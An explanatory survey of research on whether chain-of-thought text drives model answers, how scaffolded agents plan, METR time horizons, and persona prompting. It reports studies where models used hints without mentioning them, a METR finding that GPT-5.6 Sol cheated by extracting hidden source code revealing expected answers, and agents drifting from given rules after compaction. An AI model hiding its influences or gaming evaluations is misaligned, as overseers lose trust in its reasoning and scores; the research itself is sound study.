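Reliance on the chain also varied with model size. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, larger models relied less on the chain, and models of any given size relied less on it when the sums were easier. This is probably because a model uses the chain less when it can do the task without one. Lanham and colleagues had no independent record of the model's internal computation, so they could rule out particular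 kinds of unfaithfulness but couldn't confirm that a chain was faithful.

### Answering sub-questions in separate contexts

At about the same time, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tried to make the answer depend more on the written reasoning. When asked whether Scooby Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch, the model wrote sub-questions about what animal Scooby Doo is, how big a Great Dane is and how big a pouch is. It answered each one in a new context that didn't contain the original question, and could then use the answers to write more sub-questions. Finally, it answered the original question in a call that included all the sub-questions and their answers.

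They compared this method with ordinary chain of thought and with a version in which the model wrote the sub-questions and answers in a single context. They tested a model built on the same base model as Claude 1.3, using 1,200 questions from four sets. Higher sensitivity in the table means the answer depended more on the written reasoning.

| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions, one context | Sub-questions, separate contexts |
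|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to truncation | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to inserted errors | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy with a biased prompt | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

The question-and-answer format alone accounts for most of the gain on inserted errors. The separate contexts account for nearly all of the gain on truncation and all of the gain on biased prompts, where the format alone made things worse. A misleading suggestion in the original question can affect a sub-answer only if the model copies it into the sub-question, but it can still affect the last call. The biased-prompt figure measures how far the model resists a bias, and a model can do that without becoming more likely to mention the bias.

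Using separate contexts lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with an ordinary chain of thought. The model scored 79.7% with a few examples and no written reasoning, so separate contexts kept only about a third of the gain from an ordinary chain. On elementary science questions, the model scored 85.7% with separate contexts and 88.0% when answering directly.

### Harder tasks and planted errors

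Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, examined the effect of difficulty more closely. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, corrupted one step, removed the steps after it and had the model continue. The table shows how often the model then reached a wrong answer. MMLU contains exam questions in many subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks.

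| Model | GSM8K (school maths) | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama followed errors more often on the sets they found harder. But Jia and Mu had planted wrong numbers in the maths chains and false statements in the others, so they swapped the two kinds of error and tested Gemma again to separate their effect from that of difficulty. Gemma followed false statements in only 6.5% of cases on GSM8K, but followed wrong numbers in 64.5% of cases on the multi-step arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard. Difficulty therefore explains most of the difference. The kind of error still matters, because wrong numbers had much less effect on hard tasks involving logic or counting.

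The size of the effect is less certain. In a random sample from BIG-Bench Hard, human annotators found that the model had followed the error in 24% of cases, compared with 44% under automatic scoring. The order of the three sets stayed the same.

Difficulty here means low accuracy, and a model can score badly because it lacks knowledge or because a problem takes many steps. Within MMLU, Gemma followed 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology and 53.7% in "global facts". Recalling a fact takes little calculation, so Gemma may have accepted false statements there because it didn't know they were false.

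The DeepSeek model followed few errors on any set. Jia and Mu suggest that its reasoning training taught it to check its work. A low rate of following errors can therefore mean either that a model ignored the chain or that it read the chain and corrected it. Jia and Mu used another model to tell these cases apart, but the results depended on its instructions. Among the cases in which Gemma recovered, the estimated share in which it silently ignored the error ranged from 4% to 89%.

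Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested written steps by changing the model's internal activations. Their puzzles needed two to six look-ups in a list of invented facts. For each written step, they ran a version of the puzzle in which that step had a different result, then copied the activations for the step into the original run. They counted the step as used only if the answer changed to the one the new result implied. In Qwen3-4B, 76.9% of steps met this standard, compared with 88.2% when they edited the text instead. The gap was widest, at 20 percentage points, on the shortest puzzles, so editing tests may overstate how much a model uses its steps on easy problems.

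Qwen3-4B used its steps about equally at every length. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the rate of use fell from 68.4% with two look-ups to 29.7% with six. Jia and Mu found the opposite trend, so harder problems don't always make a model depend more on what it wrote.

### The commitment boundary

An answer can depend on the first half of a chain and not on the second. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut each chain after every sentence and made the model answer immediately. If pᵢ is the probability of the model's preferred answer after i sentences, the *commitment boundary* is the sentence with the largest increase:

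$$i^{*}=\arg\max_i\,(p_i-p_{i-1})$$

Scalena and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B on competition maths, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. They kept only chains that made a large difference to the model's confidence. In gpt-oss, the largest increase in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer tended to settle suddenly. Gemma often reached the point where its answer settled after 13–23% of the chain, and gpt-oss after 43–68%. After that point, the models often wrote that they should check or reconsider, but the answer they gave when interrupted stayed the same. Scalena and colleagues call this later text *epiphenomenal*, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

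They then changed numbers at random in gpt-oss's chains for the 2025 AIME. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed 20% after it. At 50%, the figures were 27% and 72%. The comparison isn't quite even, because they removed the later text when they corrupted the earlier part, but kept the earlier text when they corrupted the later part. Changing half the numbers after the boundary still changed 28% of answers, so the later text still affected the answer.

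Finding the boundary afterwards also can't prove that later checks are useless, because a check that revealed a mistake would have changed the answer and probably moved the boundary later. Scalena and colleagues avoided this problem by training small classifiers to detect the boundary from the model's activations and using them to stop the reasoning early. This cut up to 55% of the chain with little loss of accuracy, so late checks rarely corrected an answer on these tasks.

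### Removing one sentence at a time

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested single sentences from the written reasoning of 16 models. They define *necessity* as the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer, and *sufficiency* as the share that lead to the same answer when the model sees only the question and that one sentence. The table shows some of their results for GSM8K and for classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

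| Model | Necessity, reviews | Sufficiency, reviews | Necessity, maths | Sufficiency, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 96.7% | 3.6% | 93.4% |
| Grok-4, reasoning | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

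Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most of these models write decorative reasoning, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes the answer depend on the steps. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The review stays in the prompt throughout, so GPT-5.4 can judge it again whichever sentence of the reasoning it is given. The o4-mini figures look wrong, because even random guesses between "positive" and "negative" would match the original answer about half the time, not 1.6%. The program that read the answers may have missed many of them, which would also have inflated necessity. Basu and Chakraborty report an error of this kind on another task, where correcting the program lowered Claude's necessity from 73% to 3.5%. They also inferred from Grok-4's behaviour that it lacked reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, because its developer hadn't disclosed how it trained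 the model.

Writing a chain of thought raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on the maths problems by 55 points, yet removing a single sentence changed only 3.6% of answers. Repetition could explain this. If one sentence gives a result and the next uses it, removing either one still leaves the result in the chain.

Basu and Chakraborty reject repetition as a general explanation. They argue that with k independent routes to an answer, necessity can be at most 1/k, so GPT-5.4's 0.1% on reviews would require at least 1,000 routes. But their inequality implies *at most* 1,000 routes. Two routes are enough to reduce necessity to zero, because removing a sentence from one leaves the other intact.

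*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports a similar result for four models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. At every level of difficulty, for more than 90% of steps, deleting that step alone did not change the answer. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) notes that some chains contain "shortcut" steps that are enough on their own, which can make sufficiency an invalid measure for the whole chain.

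### Steps that look important

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, compared how important a step looks with how much it changes the model's prospects. They had the model finish each chain 50 times from every step, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of step a, after the text s, is

$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

where V is the probability of reaching that answer before the step and Q the probability after it. In one geometry problem, the model wrote at two points that it might have made an error and should check. The first check changed nothing. The second uncovered a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

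Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text. Larger models beat a simple baseline, but all fell well short of the best score the sampling noise allowed. Extra training brought one model close to that limit on chains with wrong answers, but not on chains with correct ones. This may be because a mistake is often visible in the text, while the value of a correct step depends on what the original model would have written without it.

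Their main measurements came from small Qwen3 models on maths problems. Nearly every chain for the hard AIME problems had at least one step that mattered, but fewer did for the easier sets. This fits Jia and Mu's finding about difficulty.

With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-1.7B had a high chance of success from the first step in 61% of responses, up from 24%. Du and colleagues conclude that these problems were effectively solved before the response began, but this is doubtful because V includes the benefit of all the reasoning still to come. Before starting a problem, a person who is good at long division already has a high chance of getting it right but doesn't yet know the answer.

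### Why the tests disagree

The five-cup puzzle shows how far these measures can differ on a single chain. Suppose a model tracks the ball through 1,000 swaps, writes the ball's position after each one, and never makes a mistake or looks back to check.

| Test | Result | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the whole chain | The model guesses and is right 20% of the time | The chain is essential |
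| Change one position and let the model continue | The final position is always wrong | Every line matters |
| Delete one line and ask for the answer | The answer stays the same | No line matters |
| Finish the chain many times from each line | The model is right every time | No line matters |
| Cut after each line and ask for the answer | The model guesses until near the end | Almost all of the chain is needed |

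Changing a position in the chain always leads to a wrong answer because two balls under different cups can never end up under the same one. Deleting a line doesn't change the answer because the last line still gives it. If the deleted line is the last one, the model has only one swap left to work out. By Basu and Chakraborty's measure, this chain has zero necessity, although the model can't solve the puzzle without the chain.

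*How Much Thinking is Enough?* found almost every individual step dispensable on MATH-500, but removing the whole chain sharply reduces accuracy. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that erasing the chains of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters lowered their accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME problems by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did no harm, because the answer could still be read from them, but shuffling the tokens was as damaging as erasing everything.

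Different tests may also explain why one DeepSeek model seems to depend on its steps while another doesn't. Basu and Chakraborty deleted a sentence and asked for the answer, which gave the model little chance to make up for the missing sentence. Jia and Mu let the model keep writing after an error, so it could correct itself. A reasoning model could need its chain of thought and still recover from a mistake in it. The two models also differ in size.

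Findings about difficulty differ partly because researchers selected different chains. Scalena and colleagues found that the choice of model affected the boundary more than the difficulty of the task did, but they had already dropped the chains that made little difference. This removed many of the easy cases in which other researchers found unused reasoning.

### Unfaithful as an explanation, necessary as memory

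Much of the evidence against treating a chain of thought as an explanation of the answer comes from tests that give a model a hint and check whether its reasoning mentions it. In 2025, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* reported that when the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with the same kinds of hint and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Part of the variation comes from the scoring, since three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

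Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain that leaves out a hint is incomplete but not necessarily false. In three small models, at least 80% of chains failed the hint test. Yet in many set-ups, replacing a failed chain with dots changed the answer more than 20% of the time, and in one case 60%, so some of these chains still affected the answer.

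Their other main argument is less convincing. When they sampled 16 chains per question, Gemma had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor's hint at least once. But if each chain had only a 13% chance of mentioning it, 16 independent chains would include a mention 89% of the time, and a user normally sees only one. Sampling more chains made little difference when the hint was in metadata or a visual mark.

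A stronger reply, suggested by the evaluation organisation METR in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), is to treat the chain more as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning than as a story about the model's reasoning. *State over Tokens* (2025) similarly describes the chain as "externalized computational state", which holds what the next pass needs and leaves out the rest. A commenter on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* observed that following a hint takes so little computation that it can happen within one pass. A long enough line of reasoning, however, has to go through the text.

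He and colleagues turned this into a theorem. They define a task's *ceiling* as the best accuracy possible for a computation whose depth doesn't grow with the input. Because a single pass has fixed depth, no transformer, however it was trained, can stay above the ceiling once its chain is replaced by text that doesn't depend on the chain's contents. One version of the cup puzzle asks for the combined effect of many rearrangements of five objects. Its ceiling is no better than guessing if the conjecture that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ holds. Small transformers trained on this task solved it at every length tested when they had their chains, but their accuracy fell to chance when He and colleagues erased the chains.

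The theorem applies whether or not people can understand the chain, so it doesn't guarantee that they can. A model could in principle use words to mean something other than what they ordinarily mean. The theorem also gives no figure for most real tasks, because nobody knows the ceilings for benchmarks such as MATH-500 and AIME.

A model can also use its chain without revealing why the chain took the direction it did. Zaman and Srivastava found that unmentioned hints changed answers partly by changing the chain. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem in which the prompt suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation with 0.8 as an intermediate value, and an analysis of its activations showed that it had got that value by working backwards from 4. In the TV problem, a model influenced by the professor might write that the question concerns only TV owners, and then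 use that sentence to reach 24%. Deleting the sentence could change the answer, even though the sentence doesn't reveal the professor's influence.

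## How does a scaffolded model form a plan and carry it out?

An agent's plan is text that its model writes, such as a list in the context, a file on disk or a few sentences in a chain of thought. The plan guides the work only if a later model call has it as input.

### The loop

With a plan, the basic agent loop becomes:

1. The scaffold puts the goal into the context, with any limits on time and money and a description of the tools.
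2. The model drafts a plan.
3. The model chooses an action for the next unfinished step, and the scaffold carries it out.
4. The scaffold adds the result to the context.
5. The model keeps the plan, changes it or starts a new one.
6. The scaffold returns to step 3 unless the model declares the job finished, a test confirms it or a budget runs out.

In the search for a venue in Leeds, the plan might be to list halls that hold 40 people, get quotes and take the cheapest. When the model finds that the Mill Room has no space on 12 March, it can try the next hall. If every hall is full, it needs a new plan, such as asking the user for another date.

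AutoGPT already worked roughly this way in 2023. According to *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, a scripted prompt had the model split the goal into subgoals, each of which led to an action. Another call then checked whether the subgoal had succeeded, and the system tried again or moved on. AutoGPT often got stuck repeating itself or strayed from the goal.

Agents still have trouble stopping at the right time. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which agents have a fixed time to improve a small language model. GPT-5.5 kept stopping early, and the testers had to tell it to continue each time.

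### Planning first, planning along the way and searching

A model can write its whole plan before it acts. In ReWOO, which Xu and colleagues published in 2023, the model writes every tool call in advance and uses placeholders for results it doesn't have yet. The scaffold runs the tool calls, then calls the model one last time to write an answer from the results. This saves computation because the model doesn't reread a growing record after every action. But a Leeds plan written this way might include a request for the Mill Room's lunch menu, and the scaffold would send it even after learning that the room was unavailable.

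In ReAct, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022, the model writes a short thought and an action, the scaffold adds the result, and the model uses that result to write its next thought. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, Google's PaLM 540B completed 71% of tasks this way, compared with 45% when it wrote actions without thoughts. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several Wikipedia articles, ReAct did slightly worse than ordinary chain of thought, with 27.4% correct compared with 29.4%. In a sample of failures, invented facts accounted for 56% of chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. However, ReAct made more reasoning errors and often repeated the same thoughts and actions.

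Tree of Thoughts, which Yao and other colleagues published in 2023, keeps several partial plans and drops the least promising. They tested it on a game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, a good first step is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Then 10 − 4 = 6, and 4 × 6 = 24. If the player starts with 9 × 13 = 117 instead, nothing can be done with 4, 10 and 117 to reach 24. The search works like this:

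```
plans = [empty plan]
repeat 3 times:
    candidates = []
    for each plan in plans:
        for each next step the model proposes:
            add (plan + next step) to candidates
    for each candidate:
        score = the model's rating of whether
                the remaining numbers can make 24
    plans = the 5 candidates with the highest scores
return the model's answer based on the best plan
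```

On 100 of the harder games, GPT-4 solved 4% with an ordinary chain of thought and 74% with this search. About 60% of the ordinary chains went wrong in the first step. When GPT-4 generated 100 ordinary chains per game, at least one was correct in 49% of games, so some of the gain came from extra computation. Search suits steps that the scaffold can simulate or undo, such as a calculation, rather than steps that an agent can't take back, such as sending an email or paying a deposit.

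All three methods fix the form of planning before the model sees the task. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) describes DOLORES, a scaffold in which the model instead writes a short program for each task. The program uses code for exact work such as counting, model calls for interpretation, and further calls to DOLORES for any part that needs more splitting. On four benchmarks of long or difficult questions, DOLORES beat the strongest competing scaffold by 24.8% on average. In more than half the settings, an 8-billion-parameter model with DOLORES beat a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, whichever competing scaffold the larger model used.

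### Keeping the plan outside the context

A long task can produce more text than the context can hold, so many agents keep their plan in a file or a task list. The file survives a crash, and people can read and edit it. The scaffold can also paste the unfinished items at the end of the context, just before the model chooses its next action. AutoGPT stored earlier steps in text files and pasted loosely matching ones back into later prompts.

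When the context is nearly full, the scaffold usually has the model summarise the record and continue from the summary, a step called *compaction*. Suppose an agent has contacted nine halls and the summary records only that the Station Loft is the best, at £1,910. If the Station Loft then withdraws, the agent no longer has its reasons for rejecting the other eight and may contact them all again. The summary may also leave out an early instruction, such as a requirement for step-free access, because none of the recent steps involved it.

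Kirgis and colleagues saw this in two six-day research projects. The agents acknowledged rules about how long to explore, how often to get reviews and how long the paper could be, but later ignored them. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this "instruction drift" partly to compaction.

A bug in their scaffold also reset the agent's context 14 times in one run and five times in the other, each time leaving it only its project files and a short note about the error. This accidentally tested how well files replace a lost context. The run with more resets didn't produce a noticeably worse paper, but both papers were poor, so any harm from the resets would have been hard to see.

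### How errors add up

Errors build up over the steps of a plan, as they do over a scaffold's calls. If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that all of them succeed is only about 37%.

Now suppose a check after each step catches 90% of errors, never rejects correct work and makes the model try again. If p is the reliability of a single attempt and c is the share of errors the check catches, the result it finally accepts is correct with probability

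$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)(1-c)}=\frac{0.99}{0.99+0.01\times0.1}\approx0.9990$$

All 100 steps then succeed about 90% of the time.

This calculation assumes that retries are independent. If half the errors instead come from steps that the model gets wrong every time, the chance of a flawless plan falls to about 58%. The check rejects each wrong answer nine times out of ten, but with unlimited retries it eventually accepts one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a similar pattern for whole tasks. Among tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

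False alarms mainly slow the agent down. If the check also rejects one correct result in ten, the agent makes about 11% more attempts, but the success rate falls only from 90% to 89%. The calculation treats every error as fatal, though many are harmless or easy to repair. For example, an agent that mistypes a file name usually gets an error message and corrects the name.

### Carrying out a known plan

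Reliability can also change during a run. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needed no planning. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. Each turn listed one or more words, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but when they answered without a chain of thought, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

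Sinha and colleagues then edited the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made, even when the record's length stayed the same. Making the models larger didn't solve this, but having them reason before each answer largely did. Reasoning also let models carry out far more steps in one turn. GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000, compared with 432 for the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet.

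If old errors cause new ones, a scaffold can help by keeping the old ones out of the context. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) describes an extreme version of this approach, a system called MAKER. It solved the 20-disc Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. MAKER used fresh model calls for each move and gave them only the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these often contained mistakes. It kept sampling until one answer was k votes ahead of every other.

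If a single answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers happen to agree with one another, the vote gets a move right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

MAKER used GPT-4.1-mini, which got about 0.22% of moves wrong, or roughly one in 450, when called once per move. By the formula, a lead of two votes would give a 0.6% chance of finishing without an error, and a lead of three about 99%. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and MAKER made every move correctly. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so longer puzzles need few extra calls per move.

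The puzzle suits this method unusually well. A few lines of text describe the whole position, and Meyerson and colleagues supplied a rule that gives one correct move at each step. MAKER is strong evidence that unreliable model calls can carry out a very long plan, but the model didn't have to devise the plan.

### The dispute over planning

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, is a prominent critic of the idea that language models plan. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), he and his colleagues argue that a model can suggest plausible plans based on its training data but can't guarantee that they work or reliably check them. They propose pairing the model with external verifiers, such as a program that simulates the plan under formal rules. The verifiers report any faults to the model, which tries again until a plan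 passes. That plan is as trustworthy as the verifiers and the formal rules.

An earlier experiment from the same group supports the point about checking. On 100 problems about stacking blocks, GPT-4 solved 40% alone, 55% when it criticised its own plans and 88% with an external verifier. When it was its own critic, it approved 38 of the 45 final plans that were wrong.

PlanBench, a planning benchmark for language models, includes 600 block-stacking problems. An early GPT-3 model solved 6.8% of them and GPT-4 solved 34.3%. Another version keeps the same logical structure but replaces the names of the actions with unrelated words such as "attack" and "feast". GPT-4 solved only 4.3% of these, although the change makes no difference to a classical planning program. This suggests that GPT-4 relied heavily on familiar wording.

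Reasoning models did better. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but only about 24% of a harder set that needed at least 20 moves. In 2025, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested newer models on 360 problems based on an international planning competition. GPT-5 solved 205, one more than the established planning program LAMA, but only 152 when the names were disguised.

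These results no longer fit the flat claim that language models can't plan. But a model's plan still isn't guaranteed to be correct without a separate check, whereas LAMA derives its plans from the formal rules. Most everyday tasks have no formal rules, so they have neither LAMA nor a perfect verifier to rely on.

Evidence also suggests that models look ahead without writing a plan down. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations already represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they also inserted the idea of "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to that word.

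The ending the model planned therefore shaped the words before it, so a model that outputs one token at a time can still work towards a target. But a rhyme is only several words ahead, while a block-stacking problem can need 20 moves or more, and a careless early move makes later ones impossible.

### Time horizons in 2026

METR's *time horizon* measures how difficult a task an agent can complete. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve that relates an agent's success rate to how long the experts took. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. It isn't how long an agent can run by itself, since agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do.

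Horizons have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In June, METR (2026) estimated 11.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with an interval of 5 to 40. The model cheated in some runs. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR counted cheating as failure, and the estimate would have exceeded 270 hours if it had counted those runs as successes.

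The intervals are wide partly because the tests have few long tasks. The version METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, of which only 31 take people eight hours or more. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours,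 although both are tenfold increases.

METR's latest update, published on 20 November, added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker on work that required judgment. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Even so, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

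Models also do less well on ordinary work than the main trend suggests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates on METR's scale with figures that OpenAI and Google published for their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam calculated internal horizons of roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. However, the estimates are extrapolated from a general index of AI ability, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

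### Two research projects

Kirgis and colleagues studied how an agent plans and carries out an open-ended project. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about how language-model personas are structured and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when data no longer resembles what a model for tables was built to handle. For each question, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 for model calls, paid access to graphics processors and the open web. An author of each original paper then graded the result as a conference reviewer would.

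Before the runs, nine of 11 collaborators surveyed expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But the agents did all the engineering, including fixing crashing machines and running hundreds of experiments, and produced complete papers. People repaired one scaffold bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite. The original authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

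The original authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents then ruled ideas out with small, weak experiments and didn't return to them. The personas agent had set aside 36–48 hours to test three methods but settled on the first after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it committed to a paper arguing that the detector it had been asked to build wasn't feasible.

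The agents didn't change their approach after feedback either. An automated reviewer rejected their work in every round and raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could have started sub-agents with a clean context to try a new approach, but rarely did. The calculation with checks and retries is too optimistic here, because catching an error isn't enough if the next attempt keeps the same failed plan. An agent can see fairly precisely what to fix from a crash or an error message, but it has to work out for itself how to redesign a study when a reviewer complains that the data are too narrow.

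Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they couldn't just report that they had failed. To test whether the scaffold was the problem, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. Opus 4.8 had left more than half its money unspent in both projects, but GPT-5.6 Sol spent the full $3,000 in just over two days. It spent most of the money trying out ideas and had only a few hundred dollars left when it began writing. Its paper, too, lacked a new contribution.

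## Do several personas inside one model reason better than one?

A model can be prompted to write its working as a discussion between several personas. The same weights produce every persona's lines, so adding a "chemist" doesn't give the model any new knowledge of chemistry. The personas could still improve an answer by changing what the model writes before it. The chemist's turn might make the model more likely to state a relevant fact, and a critic's turn might lead it to look for mistakes.

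### Solo Performance Prompting

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models*, introduced a prompt that puts the whole discussion into one context. They called it Solo Performance Prompting. The prompt contains a general instruction and two worked examples, and the model then does the following:

1. It lists participants who suit the task, including a leader called "AI Assistant".
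2. It writes facts and suggestions in each participant's voice.
3. It writes a first solution in the leader's voice.
4. It writes criticism from the other participants and revises the solution, repeating this until they all approve.

One task was to write a story that mentioned, among other things, the last song on singer Jay Chou's second album. GPT-4 added a "Jay Chou Fan" to the participants. It had the fan name the song, "An Jing", before the story began and later check that the story mentioned it.

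Wang and colleagues tested the prompt on writing stories that had to include the answers to five or ten trivia questions, playing the word-guessing game Codenames, and solving logic puzzles. In the self-refinement condition, the model criticised and revised its own answer once, without personas.

| GPT-4's score | Story, 5 answers | Story, 10 answers | Codenames | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
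| Ordinary prompt | 74.6% | 77.0% | 75.4% | 57.7% |
| Chain of thought | 67.1% | 68.5% | 72.7% | 65.8% |
| Self-refinement | 73.9% | 76.9% | 64.6% | 60.0% |
| Solo Performance Prompting | 79.9% | 84.7% | 79.0% | 68.3% |

The largest gain over the best other method on each task was 7.7 points, on the stories with ten answers. On the logic puzzles, the personas beat an ordinary chain of thought by only 2.5 points, or about five puzzles out of 200. The method didn't help GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 13B. The Llama model often listed the participants and then stopped, as if waiting for a user to reply.

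In another test, Wang and colleagues fixed the participants as an "AI Assistant" and an "Expert". This version did worse on all three tasks, so specific names such as "Film Expert" may have helped GPT-4 produce the right facts. But the fixed version sometimes stopped before answering, which would also have lowered its scores. Describing each persona at greater length did not improve results further.

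The order of the text might also explain the story results. The discussion puts the trivia answers into the context before the story starts, and a prompt that simply asked for the answers first might work equally well. Wang and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how far a persona improves a model's knowledge of a subject.

### Expert roles

Many prompts use just one persona, such as "You are an expert mathematician". *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that expert personas lowered accuracy in all four subject areas of MMLU, a set of exam questions, and that the shortest persona lowered it the least.

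The effects were mixed on MT-Bench, which scores longer answers out of ten. Expert personas raised scores for extracting information by 0.65 and for science and engineering by 0.60, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding and 0.10 for maths. MT-Bench has only ten questions in each category, so the maths difference is too small to mean much. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* attributes the losses to the tasks' reliance on knowledge and skills from the model's original training, which a role doesn't add to. A role can still improve an answer's form, which counts on MT-Bench but not in a multiple-choice exam.

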